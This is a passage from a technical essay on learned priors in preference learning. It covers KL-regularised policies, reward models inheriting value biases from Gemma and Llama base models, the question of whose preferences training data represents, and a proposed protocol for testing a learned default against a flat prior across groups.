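The last sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference probabilities multiplied by exponentiated reward. It has the same form as maximum-entropy IRL with an explicit base distribution $q$, but with the reference model in place of $q$.

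For example, suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, and the reference model answers "tea" 90% of the time and "cocoa" 10%. If both answers get the same reward, these percentages don't change. If cocoa gets 1 more unit of reward than tea, the share of tea falls to 77% with $\beta = 1$, or to 14% with $\beta = 0.25$. So pretraining determines the relative probabilities of answers with equal reward, and no finite reward can make the best policy give an answer that has zero probability under the reference model. Without the penalty, the best policy would give the highest-reward answer every time.

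What Korbak and colleagues call a prior, $\pi_0$, is a distribution over answers. Like the base distribution over a driver's routes, it does not directly describe which reward functions people have. The formula describes the optimum of the objective, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which, at the same distance from the reference model, the explicit penalty gave no higher true reward than stopping training early.

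### Love and freedom

Pretraining can also influence the reward function itself, because developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in ten publicly available reward models. They used each model to score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. One developer had built reward models on both Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "love", and the Llama version gave its top scores to "freedom".

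Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, then measured this systematically. They used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest, and compared how the models ranked words from psychologists' lists about individual achievement ("agency") and relationships ("communion"). For questions about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for a Llama-based one.

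These ten models differed in other ways too, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They fitted one reward model based on Gemma and one based on Llama to the same set of about 77,000 human preferences, with identical settings. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In other runs, training on more preferences reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to mitigate it. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. The original Gemma and Llama language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to words before any preference training.

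This is strong evidence that the base model causes the gap, since the training data and procedure were the same. It is less clear why the gap lasts. It may last because each comparison affects only the relative scores of two answers to the same question, and few comparisons have much to do with love or freedom. The default would then survive for the same reason that a prior survives within the feasible set. However, the evidence comes from one-word answers, which are very different from the advice a finished assistant would give.

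A study of longer-lasting effects on language models supports the same conclusion. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From the answers they inferred how much weight each model put on being informative, being kind, and appearing to be either. They trained eight combinations of two base models, two sets of feedback and two algorithms. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Different feedback shifted them but didn't make the two base models converge, and Qwen stayed more focused on information than Llama throughout.

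The one partial exception was that, under one of the algorithms, the balance speakers seemed to want to project ended up at about 0.7 in all four combinations, on a scale from purely kind to purely informative. Murthy and colleagues trained for only one pass through the feedback, so longer training might have reduced the other differences. Their method is itself a form of IRL and starts from a uniform prior over the weights.

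### Asking a language model for the reward

A designer can use a language model's knowledge more deliberately, to narrow down the candidate reward functions in IRL. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person demonstrates a task to a robot arm and describes it in words. A language model marks which features of the situation matter, and the training penalises any reward function that responds to the others. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that combined demonstrations with language, though the model can mark the wrong features when the instructions are ambiguous.

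*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward function as a computer program. An evolutionary search repeatedly revises the candidate programs to fit expert behaviour. The resulting rewards led to strong policies in simulated robotics, grid worlds and phone tasks, and a person can read the program before anyone uses it.

Asked what reward explains the driver's left turn at the church, a language model would probably suggest "being home" before "turning left". But such suggestions act as a prior that nobody has written down. If the model writes its reward function as a readable program, people can see what it proposed, but not which reward functions it was unlikely to propose, such as one for a driver who likes left turns.

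### Whose preferences?

One problem with learned defaults is who supplied the evidence. Korbak and colleagues note that most studies of preference training recruited raters from the United States alone or from the United States and Southeast Asia. In two studies they cite, pairs of raters agreed on the better answer only 68% and 72% of the time, so it is hard to treat the ratings as measurements of one set of human preferences.

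The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues compared the ten reward models' rankings with one from a website where 12,515 people had chosen between pairs of things, people and ideas. The average rank correlation with the website was 0.29, which means a model and the users agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs. Two reward models agreed on about 78%. Reward models therefore resemble one another more than they resemble these users, though the users weren't a representative sample and could also see pictures.

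Some of the differences are troubling. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th out of roughly 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups often appear in answers that raters reject as unsafe, so the models learn to give those names low scores in any context. If this is right, the models devalue these groups because of an attempt to prevent harm to them.

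A model that fits one reward function to everybody can also lose minority preferences. If 80% of people prefer tea and 20% prefer coffee, a single noisy chooser whose reward for tea is $\ln 4$ higher than for coffee reproduces these shares exactly. An assistant that maximises this reward would bring everyone tea. A hierarchical prior keeps the differences between people, but it can still misrepresent how those differences are distributed. If half the population has a reward gap of +2 and the other half −2, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts 38% of people within 1 unit of indifference, although everyone is 2 units away from it.

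Evidence about one person's preferences can also conflict. Clara writes that she wants to eat less cake, but there is an empty cake box in her kitchen. A prior learned from text would give more weight to what people say they want, while one learned from observing people in their kitchens would give more weight to what they do. Averaging the two wouldn't settle which one an assistant should follow, because choosing between them requires a normative assumption.

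A system that learns its defaults from people can also assume that they chose present arrangements and want to keep them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the reward they infer will usually favour keeping a room as it is, which conflicts with any instruction to change it. Suppose a building has had steps at its entrance for a century because nobody consulted the people who couldn't climb them. A robot that learned from the building might resist putting in a ramp. Old text poses a similar problem for language models if attitudes have since changed.

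### Testing a learned default

Despite these objections, the assumptions in a learned prior can be inspected and tested. Flat priors can be tested too, as ballots showed for the impartial culture. But if a learned prior fails for some group, a designer can improve it with evidence from that group, while doing the same to a flat prior would make it no longer flat.

A test for a household assistant might go like this:

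1. Fix the learned prior, a flat prior for comparison, and the model of behaviour before collecting any new data.
2. Recruit people who didn't contribute to the learned prior, including extra members of small groups. A random sample of 500 would contain only about ten people from a group that makes up 2% of the population.
3. Record each person's choices in a familiar setting, then change the options or their consequences and record more.
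4. Score each prior by the probability it gave to each choice, both before seeing anything from that person and after seeing one, ten and a hundred of their choices.
5. Compare the scores separately for each group.

The change of setting matters because the priors will eventually make nearly the same predictions in the familiar setting, as they did for Ana before she could go for a walk.

The separate scores matter because a good average can hide a bad result for some people. If a learned prior gives tea a probability of 0.8 for everyone, and 80% of people do choose tea, its average log loss is 0.72 bits, better than the 1 bit for a flat prior that gives tea and coffee equal probability. But its loss for the coffee drinkers is 2.32 bits, more than twice that of the flat prior. The scores after ten choices would show how quickly its predictions for coffee drinkers improve.

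If the prior comes from a language model, the designer should also repeat the test with a different base model, as Christian and colleagues did for reward models. If the assistant's advice changes while the human data stay the same, the difference comes from the base model.

Good predictions aren't enough to show that the advice is good, since all the explanations of Clara's cake predict the same evenings. Testing the advice requires a standard set in advance, such as whether Clara wants to keep the assistant after a month with it, or whether she meets a goal she wrote down at the start. These two standards could give opposite results, so the designer should publish the choice of standard along with the scores and let the people the assistant is meant to help object to it.
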